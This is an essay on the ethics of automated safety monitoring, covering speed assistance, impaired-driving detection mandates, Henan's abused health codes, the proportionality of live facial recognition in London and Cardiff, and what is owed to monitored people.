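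Drivers can override speed control by pressing the accelerator harder, and the carmaker is not allowed to make them push it all the way to the floor. They can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

The regulation's accuracy requirement is tolerable only because the driver can override the system. On a test drive of about 400 kilometres, the system must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance, and for at least 80% on each type of road, so it could pass while being wrong for 40 kilometres. Damaged signs and bad weather make some errors unavoidable, which is why the regulation leaves the driver responsible for obeying the law. If a car mistook a 50 km/h sign on a slip road for the motorway limit and could not go any faster, the lorry behind might hit it. With an override, the driver can press the pedal and speed up again within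 a second or two.

The regulation also keeps the system from going further and reporting drivers to employers or insurers. The system may not use biometric information, and it may not keep or transmit records of particular speeding incidents unless its own operation or another vehicle rule, such as the one on crash recorders, requires it.

To justify the rule, the European Commission argued that even slightly lower speeds prevent many crashes and make others less severe. A common rule of thumb in road safety research is that fatal crashes vary with roughly the fourth power of average speed. By this estimate, a 5% drop in average speed would reduce fatal crashes by about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴).

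How much the systems reduce speed is less clear and probably depends on the version. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, calls the systems that cut engine power the most effective and the best liked. An ETSC presentation describes a 2020 experiment by Carsten and colleagues in which each participant drove once with no system and once with each of five versions, from a beep to full speed control. The participants could exceed the limit but could not switch the system off, so the experiment does not show how many drivers would switch it off in their own cars.

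Carmakers have to supply that information. For two years from July 2024, national authorities had to send the Commission figures, at least every six months, on how much of the time drivers switched the systems off or overrode them. The figures do not cover crashes.

### Impaired-driving technology in the United States

In November 2021 the US Congress went much further. It gave the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), three years to require technology in new passenger cars that detects impaired drivers and then prevents or limits driving. Under the definition set out in NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), the technology may judge impairment from how the person drives, measure whether their blood alcohol has reached the legal limit (0.08 grams per decilitre in most states), or do both. It must also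 work passively, so the driver doesn't have to do anything, such as blow into a tube.

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the HALT Act, as MADD calls it, will save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented (MADD, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026), NHTSA recorded 11,904 deaths from alcohol-impaired driving in 2024. The technology would have to prevent more than four in five of these deaths, so the estimate is plausible only if nearly every car has a system that nearly always works. That would take many years because the mandate covers only new cars.

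No such system is on sale. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the previous report to Congress, describes a review of 331 technologies, none of them a commercial product that could identify alcohol impairment during driving. Breath sensors and touch sensors, which shine light into the skin, are the furthest along. Existing driver cameras mostly detect drowsiness and distraction, although Seeing Machines, the maker of Guardian, has announced one to detect alcohol impairment. NHTSA also has to write a test that any carmaker can repeat, and it has built a prototype that imitates a drunk person's breath.

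The right response also depends on when the car detects impairment. If it detects alcohol before setting off, it can stay parked. If it detects impairment on a motorway, stopping in the lane could get the driver killed, and NHTSA also worries about leaving an impaired person stranded somewhere unfamiliar. One of the agency's current projects is a dashboard warning light. This would be a private warning, the mildest type of intervention, and would not by itself satisfy a law that requires the car to prevent or limit driving.

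Accuracy is the hardest obstacle because Americans make so many driving trips, about 227 billion a year. NHTSA warns that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. That estimate seems too low, since one error in every 1,000 trips comes to 227 million a year.

Nearly all of those errors would affect sober people, because few trips involve a drunk driver. NHTSA quotes an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, about one for every 1,800 trips. If the error rate is the same for sober and impaired drivers, the false-alarm formula gives these results:

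| Wrong results | Wrong blocks a year | Wrong blocks a day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 227 million | 622,000 | 36% |
| 1 in 100,000 trips | 2.3 million | 6,200 | 98% |

If drivers make a billion trips a day, one wrong block in every 100,000 trips would strand 10,000 drivers daily. For someone who makes 1,000 trips a year, that rate means one wrong block per century, while a rate of one in 1,000 means one per year. These averages assume that errors are random, but they probably wouldn't be, because a camera that misreads one person's drooping eyelid will keep misreading it.

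If the system did save 10,000 lives a year at the lower error rate, it would wrongly block about 227 trips for each life saved. How much harm a wrong block does depends largely on the system's design. Many people would accept that ratio if a wrong block meant a ten-minute delay and a second test. It would be harder to accept if each one left someone at the roadside overnight, or trapped someone trying to get away from a violent partner.

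The law also faces opposition in Congress. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against blocking its funding, despite objections about privacy and due process, according to CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*. But in June, the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment under which the government "may study" the technology instead, though a committee vote does not change the law by itself. In July, Scott Perry, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill to repeal the mandate (McGreevy, 2026, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*).

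By late October 2026, NHTSA had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule, according to Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026). The original deadline passed in November 2024, and the law allows an extension of up to three years. Delay also harms people. Abbas Taylor, a bereaved relative who supports the law, told the Associated Press that when carmakers ask for more time, families hear that "more people need to die" (*Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?*, AM 590 The Answer).

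Opponents call the technology a kill switch, which suggests that somebody outside the car could shut the car down. MADD replies that the law does not authorise remote shutdown, tracking or the sharing of drivers' data. This is a fair correction, but the definition NHTSA quotes doesn't rule them out either. A system that processes everything on board and transmits no data is far harder to misuse than one that takes instructions from a server.

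### The red codes in Henan

China's COVID-19 health codes, which needed little or no AI, show how badly a system that takes instructions from a server can go wrong. People had to present a coloured code on an app to enter public places and use services. According to the news site Sixth Tone, a red code was meant only for people with the virus and their close contacts.

In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. In June, many found that their COVID health codes had turned red, which kept some out of the city and stopped others from reaching the banking regulator's office. By 15 June, the international press had reported the complaints (Chang and Luo, 2022, *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*).

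The city's disciplinary authorities opened an inquiry two days later and published the result on 22 June. Two officials at the city's epidemic control headquarters, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had "decided without authorisation" to change the codes, according to Asia Financial. Two other officials and a manager at a local data company carried out the change. Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* reports that depositors in the banks had their codes turn red when they scanned the posters at the entrances to venues in Zhengzhou. In total, 1,317 people's codes turned red. Of these people, 871 were outside Zhengzhou and had only scanned a picture of a venue's code that somebody sent them.

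Better detection would not have prevented the abuse, because the officials were not trying to detect the virus. The system's design made the abuse easy. A central database determined the colour, so officials could change it without touching anyone's phone, and they evidently did not need a positive test or a record of contact with an infected person. Stations, shops and offices all relied on the same code, so one false entry restricted a person nearly everywhere at once. The decentralised NHS app gave officials no comparable power.

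Written rules did not prevent the abuse. Cao (2022) noted in *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud*, when the inquiry opened, that Henan already had regulations on managing health codes. The authorities punished all five people, but depositors reported red codes again the following month. Yicai Global could not establish why in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*. Whatever the cause, punishing the people responsible gave depositors no safeguard against another false code.

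### Override, review, time limits and appeal

An override lets a person who has been wrongly restricted lift the restriction immediately, without having to persuade anybody. One objection is that this defeats the purpose of the restriction, since a driver determined to speed will push the pedal harder and a drunk driver will press whatever button makes the car start. The drunk driver is the more serious case, because alcohol impairs the judgement on which the override relies.

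For speeding, the reply is fairly convincing. Many drivers exceed the limit through habit or inattention, and a car that slows down unless they press the accelerator harder makes them decide whether to speed. ETSC wanted drivers to go through several steps to switch the system off, so that they would not confuse this with a brief override. That seems right, since someone overtaking a tractor needs a few seconds above the limit, not a whole journey without the system.

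The reply is weaker for drunk driving. Suppose the system makes one error in 1,000 trips and 30% of impaired drivers use the override. The system fails to stop about 38 million of the 127 million impaired trips, and those drivers may well be the most dangerous. But the override also lets sober drivers complete 227 million trips that the car would otherwise have blocked. At that accuracy, a block without an override is very hard to defend. At one error in 100,000 trips, the override frees only 2.3 million sober trips, and the objection becomes much stronger. The regulator could then allow a weaker override, such as one emergency start a month at low speed with the hazard lights flashing.

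Courts already impose a stricter version on some people. An ignition interlock makes the driver blow into a device before the car will start, and NHTSA considers these devices proven to prevent impaired driving by people with a previous conviction. A block that is hard to get around is more acceptable in these cases because a court has a reason to suspect that particular driver. Wider use of interlocks might also prevent some of the same deaths as testing everyone, which raises the question of whether testing everyone is necessary.

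Human review before a block takes effect suits decisions that can wait, such as banning someone from a shop. Reviewing blocks on cars would be less expensive than it sounds. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a national system would produce nearly a million blocks a day, counting both correct and mistaken ones, and about 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts could check them at a minute each. But the reviewers would need to see inside the car, which would create the stream of private video that the law's opponents fear. A second breath test in the car would be a better check. Human review also protects people only from the machine's mistakes. In Zhengzhou the fault lay with the humans, and a more useful safeguard would have been a system that could not turn a code red without a laboratory result or a contact record, and that logged every change for an outside body to inspect.

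Time limits reduce the harm of the errors that remain. If a block ends automatically unless the operator has new evidence to renew it, the work falls on the operator rather than on the person who is blocked. The right length depends on the danger. A car could offer another test after fifteen minutes, and a red code could lapse after a few days without a positive result.

An appeal has to be resolved quickly enough to prevent the harm a wrongful restriction would cause. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wanted people to have opportunities to challenge public health measures "in preparation and in practice". The depositors' complaints succeeded only after they went to the press, and the official finding came at least a week after the codes had kept them from protesting. An appeal can't replace an override for a driver outside a hospital at night, because even an hour is too long to wait. Drivers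 still need a way to appeal so that someone can fix the cause when the camera keeps misreading their face.

NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule, so it can still choose among these designs. The law lets the technology "prevent or limit" driving, so a car that held an apparently drunk driver to 30 km/h might meet the requirement. A sober driver wrongly flagged as drunk could then still drive away from danger, but a drunk driver could also keep driving near pedestrians.

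## Balancing: small intrusions on many people and live facial recognition

A car that wrongly refuses to start does a lot of harm to one person, whereas live facial recognition mostly does a little harm to each of many people. A system with a camera on a police van measures the face of everyone who walks past and, for nearly all of them, deletes the measurements at once. Hardly any of these people would notice a loss. But London's police scan more than three million faces a year, and it is not obvious whether that many small intrusions add up to something serious.

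Before weighing benefits against burdens, an assessor has to decide which benefits and burdens count, and whether the burdens on different people may be added together.

### Which benefits and burdens count

In *An Eye for an Eye*, the philosopher Kevin Macnish (2015) bases his answer on Thomas Hurka's work on the ethics of war. Hurka argued that only some of a war's good effects can help to justify it. For example, the Second World War revived the American economy, but that does not count in the war's favour at all, because it is wrong to kill people to revive an economy.

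Macnish applies this to a case from 2008, when Poole council followed a family for two weeks because it suspected them of lying about their address to get a school place. The aim of catching parents who cheat had to justify the surveillance. Deterring other parents could add some weight, but could not alone have justified following this family. Macnish gives no weight to benefits he calls peripheral, such as the jobs of the staff who followed the family. He also excludes the possible discovery of crimes that the watchers have no evidence of beforehand. Otherwise the police could justify watching any petty burglar on the grounds that the burglar might also be a terrorist. On this view, the police presumably could not defend facial recognition by citing the drugs they find on people stopped for something else.

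Macnish does not restrict the harms in the same way. Economic losses count, and so do effects decades away if people can reasonably foresee them. But a harm weighs less if the person who suffers it is responsible for the situation. A phone tap still harms the privacy interest of someone building a bomb at home, but that harm counts for less than the harm the same tap would do to an innocent neighbour. In doubtful cases Macnish would presume that surveillance is disproportionate, though he does not present this as a final answer.

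The war model divides the people a war harms into attackers, whose actions make them liable to harm, and bystanders, who are harmed as a side effect. Kira Vrist Rønn and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Out of Proportion?*, argue that the model fits poorly when the state intentionally watches people who are not liable to any harm. A tap on a suspect's phone that also records the suspect's mother resembles the bystander case, but facial recognition does not, because the police can find the wanted person only by measuring every passer-by's face. Most writers on war think that harming an innocent person as a means needs far more justification than harming one as a side effect, so a test designed for side effects would be too lenient for facial recognition.

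Comparing people's faces is itself the intrusion, so it would be a weak reply for a police force to say that it intends only to compare faces and not to intrude on anyone. It could more plausibly say that a scan is so much milder than a bomb that it would pass even the stricter test.

Frej Klem Thomsen (2019), in *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, rejects Macnish's restriction on which benefits count. He holds that surveillance is proportional if it does at least as much good as bad, counting every good and bad, including the practice officers get with their equipment. He calls Macnish's categories ad hoc because Macnish admits he has no principle for distinguishing peripheral benefits from those that add weight. Thomsen's account need not be utilitarian, since it allows separate conditions, such as rights, and allows the well-being of wrongdoers to be given less weight.

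Thomsen is right that the categories lack a principle, but his own account has an awkward result, which Macnish anticipated. If every good counts, so does the pleasure of a voyeur behind the camera, and enough pleasure could make the surveillance proportional. Thomsen and Macnish mostly agree about facial recognition, because both count catching dangerous people as a benefit. They may disagree about whether saving money counts. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, says the technology saves officers' time and ultimately money. Thomsen would count the savings, while Macnish would first ask whether saving money is the kind of aim that can help to justify watching people.

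Like the controlled trials of cab cameras, Thomsen measures surveillance against what would have happened without it. In his example, the police install cameras during a period of rioting and crime falls moderately, but it would have fallen further without the resentment that the cameras caused. (He later argues that a necessity condition could replace balancing altogether, apart from some use as a rough first filter.)

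An account of proportionality that weighs all the bad effects of surveillance seems to require adding up the burdens on everyone, but a British court has refused to do this.

### Edward Bridges and the cameras in Cardiff

The leading British case is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Edward Bridges, a Cardiff civil liberties campaigner, challenged a live facial recognition system called AFR Locate, which the force used about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events.

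The software finds each face in the live video and turns its features into a set of numbers. It compares these with the numbers for each face on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If the score passes a threshold, a police officer at a screen looks at both pictures. If the officer agrees that they match, colleagues nearby may speak to the person.

The system could scan 50 faces a second, and the force intended it to process as many people as possible. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. When there was no match, the system deleted the face and its measurements immediately and no officer saw them, though the force kept the ordinary video for 31 days. Officers put up large notices and handed out cards, but the court thought it reasonable to suppose that many people did not know the police were scanning them.

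Bridges complained about two days in particular. On 21 December 2017 a van stood in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, from 8 am to 4 pm. The watchlists named one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of any crime. The software suggested ten matches, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. Bridges was within about three metres of the van and says he saw no notice until he was close to it.

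On 27 March 2018, the cameras faced the entrance of an arms fair where Bridges was protesting. The only match correctly identified a woman with a suspended sentence for a bomb hoax at the previous year's fair. Officers took no action beyond telling the event's commander that she was there.

Bridges won his appeal mainly because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The judges therefore did not need to consider balancing, but they gave their view because they had heard full argument on it. The lower court had found a fair balance because the police had used the cameras openly, for a limited time and in a small area, nobody was wrongly arrested, and any intrusion on Bridges lasted only an instant.

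Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires, objected that the lower court had weighed the interests of the whole community against the intrusion on one man. He argued that it should also have counted the intrusion on everyone else who was in Queen Street or at the arena.

The Court of Appeal's first answer was that Bridges had complained about what the police did to him on two days, not about a general policy. The judges accepted that if he had challenged a policy, it might well have been right to count everyone it affected. Their second, broader answer was that the effect on each of the others was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and a very slight impact "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". They said balancing is "not a question of simple multiplication" and calls for judgement.

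### What is wrong with refusing to multiply

In one sense the court is plainly right. If a man pushing through a crowded train treads on thirty people's toes, no one's toe hurts more because he trod on the others. But he has a reason to consider the number when deciding whether to push through. Likewise, the court's answer fits the question of how badly the police treated Bridges, but not the question of whether they should use the cameras.

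The court also measured benefit and burden differently. It considered the total benefit to "the community", most of whom gained very little from two arrests in Queen Street, but only the individual burden on each passer-by. Adding up only the benefits favours surveillance, whatever the facts are. A consistent comparison would use either one resident's share of the benefit and one passer-by's share of the burden, which are both tiny, or the two totals, which are both much larger.

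Suppose a police force replaces one facial recognition van with a hundred. The number of arrests might rise a hundredfold, but under the court's method the burden would still be that of one person walking past one camera. The balance would then shift further in favour of scanning with every extra person scanned. The method is incomplete because it assigns the same burden to scanning a street as to scanning a country.

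The lower court had held that even momentary processing of a face interferes with the right to private life, and the appeal went ahead on that basis. The appeal court therefore could not treat the intrusion on each person as zero, which would have made the total zero however many people were affected.

A better defence of the result is that a woman whose stalker the police arrest may gain an enormous amount, while each passer-by loses almost nothing. Her gain is weighty even without adding other people's gains to it. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the size of the largest interest on each side, so it supports the cameras only where somebody has that much to gain. It is hard to identify anyone who had that much to gain at the arms fair.

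### Limited aggregation

Philosophers have developed this defence into the position that some harms to different people can be added together and others cannot. In an example from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue Jones now, because no number of viewers' disappointments could outweigh an hour of agony.

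Scanlon leaves room for numbers to matter. Saving a life seems more urgent than saving one person from total paralysis, but perhaps not more than saving a great many people from it. Alex Voorhoeve turned this thought into a rule in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and a decision-maker should add up only the claims that count.

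Voorhoeve decides which claims count by asking which ones a person could permissibly put ahead of a stranger's. A woman may refuse to give up her leg to save a stranger's life, so lost legs count against lives. She may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so even a billion headaches do not count against a life.

For facial recognition, this rule often supports the court's conclusion. Someone who refused a half-second scan that would prevent a rape would be behaving badly, so the burden of being scanned does not count in the balance. But small benefits also do not count when the burden on the other side is large, so the slight reassurance that many shoppers feel could not outweigh a wrongful arrest.

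The answer also depends on who is on the watchlist. If the cameras are looking for someone who stole a sandwich, a passer-by could reasonably care more about not being scanned than about catching the thief. The scans then count, and half a million of them might outweigh the benefit of catching that person. Limited aggregation therefore gives the police a reason to restrict watchlists to serious offences, whereas the court's reply does not. On this view, a list of everyone suspected of any crime in South Wales would be difficult to defend, apart from the entries for people suspected of serious offences.

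One difficulty is that a scan has only a small chance of leading to an arrest, which has some chance of preventing a rape. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare the scan with the full harm that some unknown victim will suffer or with each person's small risk of being that victim. If only the risks count, each person's expected benefit is small too, so the intrusion of being scanned becomes relevant again.

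Voorhoeve's rule also needs a threshold, so a small difference in the size of a burden can determine whether it counts in full for millions of people or not at all. And the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, which Voorhoeve accepts but many people find irrational. These are real drawbacks, but a police force that used the rule would at least have to say how serious the harms are that it hopes to prevent.

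### What changes when cameras are everywhere

So far this section has treated the burden as a set of separate scans, but some burdens grow faster than the number of cameras. People who object to being scanned can avoid a city's only camera van by taking another street, but not if there is a camera on every lamp post.

A person in a crowd is usually anonymous, because almost nobody who sees them knows who they are. One scan that the police delete at once hardly affects this anonymity. A dense network of cameras would largely end it, even if the system deleted every face that did not match, because officers could find nearly anybody within hours by adding a photograph to a watchlist. People who are not on the list would stay anonymous only as long as the police chose not to add them. When officials in Zhengzhou turned bank customers' health codes red, they showed how quickly such a choice can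 change.

Contrary to what the court said, a burden on one person can also depend on what happens to others. William Page reports on the legal blog Inforrm that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, has avoided protests where the police use facial recognition. If many people do the same, those who still go are also worse off, because a small protest has less effect and the people at it are more conspicuous.

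Macnish describes a slower change, in which children who grow up under cameras may never question them and adults who object may start to seem as if they have something to hide. He offers no data for this, and it may not happen. If it did, it would matter a good deal, but no single deployment would cause enough of it to change the outcome of a proportionality test.

Someone has to weigh the network as a whole as well as each deployment, because the small burdens added by each camera can add up to a large one. The Court of Appeal allowed for this when it accepted that a challenge to a general policy might require counting everyone affected.

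The question is becoming more practical in London, where the police have moved live facial recognition cameras from vans to street furniture. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that after a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police plan to install such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

### The London figures

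The Metropolitan Police publish more figures than most users of live facial recognition. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives figures for September 2024 to September 2025, and SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives totals for the calendar year 2025, so the two periods overlap. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the force's own count of false alerts in 2025. Liang (2026), *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, describes a separate trial by London's rail police.

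| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 10 | About 3,100 |
| Metropolitan Police, 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 1,010 | 12 | About 3,500 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, six months | Over 470,000 | 173 | Not given | About 2,700 |
| Rail police trial | Over 500,000 | None directly | 1 | – |

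The system's twelve false matches in 3.5 million are a rate of about one in 290,000, well below the limit of one in 1,000 that South Wales Police had set themselves. SE Londoner reports that false alerts in London fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56%. Wanted people are rare in a crowd, as armed people are at a stadium, but this system's false alarm rate is low enough that nearly every alert is correct.

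As on the Paris metro, a correct alert is not always useful. If the 12 false alerts were 0.56% of the total, there were about 2,100 alerts in 2025, and fewer than half led to an arrest. Some of the others were for people the police only wanted to check. At that year's Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The software also identified the other 79 correctly, and no one has reported that they were breaching theirs.

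Eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. According to the BBC, the force replied that the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. But chance is an unlikely explanation, even with so few cases. If black people had made up 13.5% of passers-by, their share of London's population in the 2021 census, the probability that eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on them by chance would be about four in a million. The police may choose areas where more black people live, but even if black people made up 40% of passers-by, the probability would be only about 1%.

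This does not prove that the software is biased. A false alert happens when a passer-by looks like somebody on the watchlist, so a list with many black people on it will produce more false alerts about black people even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The Metropolitan Police say that the National Physical Laboratory found the system balanced across ethnic groups at the thresholds they use. For balancing, though, the cause matters less than who bears the burden. The force also says that about 80% of Londoners support the cameras, which suggests that most people don't mind being scanned but doesn't show how the people most likely to be stopped by mistake feel.

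Those ten mistakes did little known harm. Officers did not stop four of the people and spoke to each of the other six for under five minutes, less than half an hour in total. Based on these figures, false alerts alone would be a weak argument against London's cameras.

The benefit of the arrests is harder to estimate. The force counts more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, 24% of them for offences linked to violence against women and girls. A breakdown of the rest by seriousness would help, because under limited aggregation the balance depends heavily on how serious the offences were. The police would also have caught some of these people later without the cameras.

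In Croydon, recorded crime fell by 10.5% from the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The Home Office cites both figures in support of live facial recognition. It gives no comparison area for either figure, and because the police put cameras where crime has been high, regression to the mean could explain part of the fall.

With these numbers it is possible to try the multiplication that the Court of Appeal refused. Suppose each scan is as bad as losing one second. An arrest then costs about 3,100 seconds, or 52 minutes, spread over 3,100 people. Most people would think that a bargain if the person arrested was dangerous. The judges could have added up the scans and, on figures like these, still found for the police. (One second is a guess, and it leaves out any loss of anonymity.)

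The balance is very different for the rail trial, which cost £320,000 and scanned half a million faces without leading to an arrest. At Croydon's rate, that many scans would have led to more than 180 arrests, so bad luck can't explain the result, and the watchlist or the stations were probably the cause. The police could not have known this before the first trial, but they would have to explain what had changed before running a second one in the same way.

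### Thompson and Carlo

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a black community worker, walked past facial recognition cameras near London Bridge. The system matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. He says the experience left him distressed, angry and afraid that it would happen again.

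Thompson and Carlo sued and lost in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, which the High Court decided on 21 April 2026. They argued that the force's September 2024 policy still left officers too much discretion, the point on which Bridges had won. The judges disagreed. The policy allows facial recognition only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. It also sets out who may go on a watchlist and which senior officers must approve each use.

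The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality, so the court did not decide whether the benefits outweigh the burdens. It refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they work, because they were not relevant to whether the rules were clear enough. Rowley said after the ruling that the question was no longer whether to use the technology but "why we would choose not to". The judgment does not support that, because a policy can be clear about when the police may scan people and still allow them to do it too often.

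According to Inforrm, the court also declined to consider how the policy would apply to permanent cameras like Croydon's, calling that speculation. Its ruling therefore does not address the cameras most likely to affect anonymity. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, and there was no sign of an appeal ruling by early December 2026.

The policy does make a good test of effectiveness possible. Inforrm explains that the police divide London into hexagons and score each one on three years of crime data. Those in the top quarter of their policing area count as hotspots. Hexagons just above and just below that cutoff should be very similar, apart from whether the police may treat them as hotspots. If crime later fell more in those just above it, the cameras would be a plausible cause, unless the police had also sent extra patrols there.

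### New rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain still has no statute written for police facial recognition. On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would introduce one, after a consultation that closed in February. An independent watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, and the software would need independent testing for bias. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), its response to the consultation, adds that the law would cover other public bodies and similar technologies. The government is also paying to triple the number of camera vans.

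The new law would require the police to use facial recognition proportionately, and only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". If Parliament adopts this wording, the condition will exclude very little, because wanted people could be present almost anywhere in a large city. The Court of Appeal had a stricter condition in mind in 2020, when it remarked that South Wales Police did not even need reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist *would* be in the area.

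William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked what its measures of necessity and proportionality would look like. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also predicted that facial recognition would spread into existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

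The European Union has been much more specific. Article 5 of its AI Act, which does not apply in Britain, bans the police from identifying people in public places by their biometric data in real time, unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack that is a genuine threat
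- finding someone suspected of an offence on a fixed list, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state must first pass its own law to allow any of these uses. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case they can start without approval but must ask for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

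These conditions resemble limited aggregation, since they let only serious harms justify scanning a crowd. The Act also addresses multiplication by making numbers count on both sides. Before each use, the authorities must consider the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned, including their "seriousness, probability and scale", and the scale of the harm if they do not use the system. Under these rules, a judge might have approved a search in Queen Street for the one person suspected of a serious crime, but not for all of the other 536 suspects.

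## Reciprocity: what is owed to the people who are monitored

A judge may approve a facial recognition search for good reasons without settling what the police owe the thousands of people whose faces they scan to find one suspect. This is a question of reciprocity, which is easiest to understand in quarantine, where the burden is heavy and everyone can see who bears it.

### What people in quarantine received

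In Upshur's 2002 version of reciprocity, as NCCHPP quotes it, society has an obligation "to facilitate individuals and communities in their efforts to discharge their duties". This obligation is practical, because people can't stay at home for ten days without food. Upshur's demand for compensation goes further, since it also covers people who could have coped without help.

*How To Lift A Lockdown* (Groen, 2020) describes how Upshur, then a family doctor in Toronto, found himself in charge of enforcing quarantine for hundreds of people during the SARS outbreak. In May 2003 the province of Ontario passed a law, backdated to late March, that protected the jobs of people who missed work because of SARS. The federal government let people in quarantine claim sickness benefit without the usual two-week wait, which would have outlasted the quarantine. Health staff phoned people at home to check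 on them, and the city and charities arranged food for those who needed it.

This support had gaps. The protected leave was unpaid, the benefit replaced only 55% of insured earnings, and most self-employed people could not claim it. Singapore paid self-employed people in quarantine a daily allowance, though it also put cameras in people's homes to check that they were there. Money also did little to relieve the isolation. Hawryluck and colleagues surveyed 129 people who had been quarantined in Toronto and found that 29% had symptoms of post-traumatic stress and 31% had symptoms of depression. Respondents chose to take part, so the true rates may have been lower.

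Support also makes people more likely to comply. In a 2006 US survey, 57% of people said that in a flu pandemic they would stay off work if health officials asked, even if their employer told them to come in, while about 35% said they would go in. But reciprocity does not depend on this effect. If everyone in Toronto had stayed at home unpaid out of civic duty, the city would still have owed them support, even though it would have had no practical need to provide it.

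### A condition or a debt

Reciprocity could be a condition, which would make it impermissible to impose a burden without support, or a debt, which would mean that whoever imposes the burden owes something afterwards, even though imposing it may be permissible.

Suppose a health officer has to confine 500 people tonight to stop a deadly infection and has no budget for their lost wages. If reciprocity is a condition of confinement, she must leave them free, and others may die. If it is a debt, she can confine them now and the government must pay them later, which seems better. But confining them with a promise to make it up later would be terrible if she had no food for them. The government can also easily default on its debt once the emergency is over and the people it owes have scattered.

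Upshur's remark about compensation fits either reading. In later work, he and two colleagues leaned towards treating reciprocity as a condition. They distinguished whether the state may use quarantine at all from whether it carries out quarantine acceptably, and made reciprocity part of the second question. On this view, a quarantine can be justified in principle but still be wrong in how it is carried out. Yet they also wrote that people whom the state fails to support may be able to seek restitution, which sounds more like a debt.

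A reasonable way to combine the readings is to ask whether the loss can be made good later. A government can repay lost wages, so that compensation can wait. Food supplies and safeguards that keep contact logs from the police have to be in place from the start, because nobody can undo a week without food or make a detective forget what was in someone's log.

Organisations that introduce safety monitoring can seldom plead urgency, as a health officer can. A haulier that plans to fit 300 cabs with cameras over a year has plenty of time to write a data policy, agree an appeals procedure and talk to its drivers. Most of what reciprocity requires should therefore be a condition of deploying a planned system.

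### Four claims

Monitored people could claim four things as the equivalent of food deliveries, which are no use to a lorry driver with a camera in the cab.

| Claim | Who owes it | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons and a voice | Whoever decides to install the system, or the government if the law requires it | Before monitoring starts |
| Protection against other uses of the data | Whoever holds the data, and lawmakers, because a company cannot bind the police or the courts | Before monitoring starts |
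| Redress for errors | Whoever acted on the alert, and the vendor if its product was at fault | A procedure beforehand, then a remedy after each error |
| A share of the safety gains | Whoever benefits, such as an employer with lower insurance costs | Once the gains appear |

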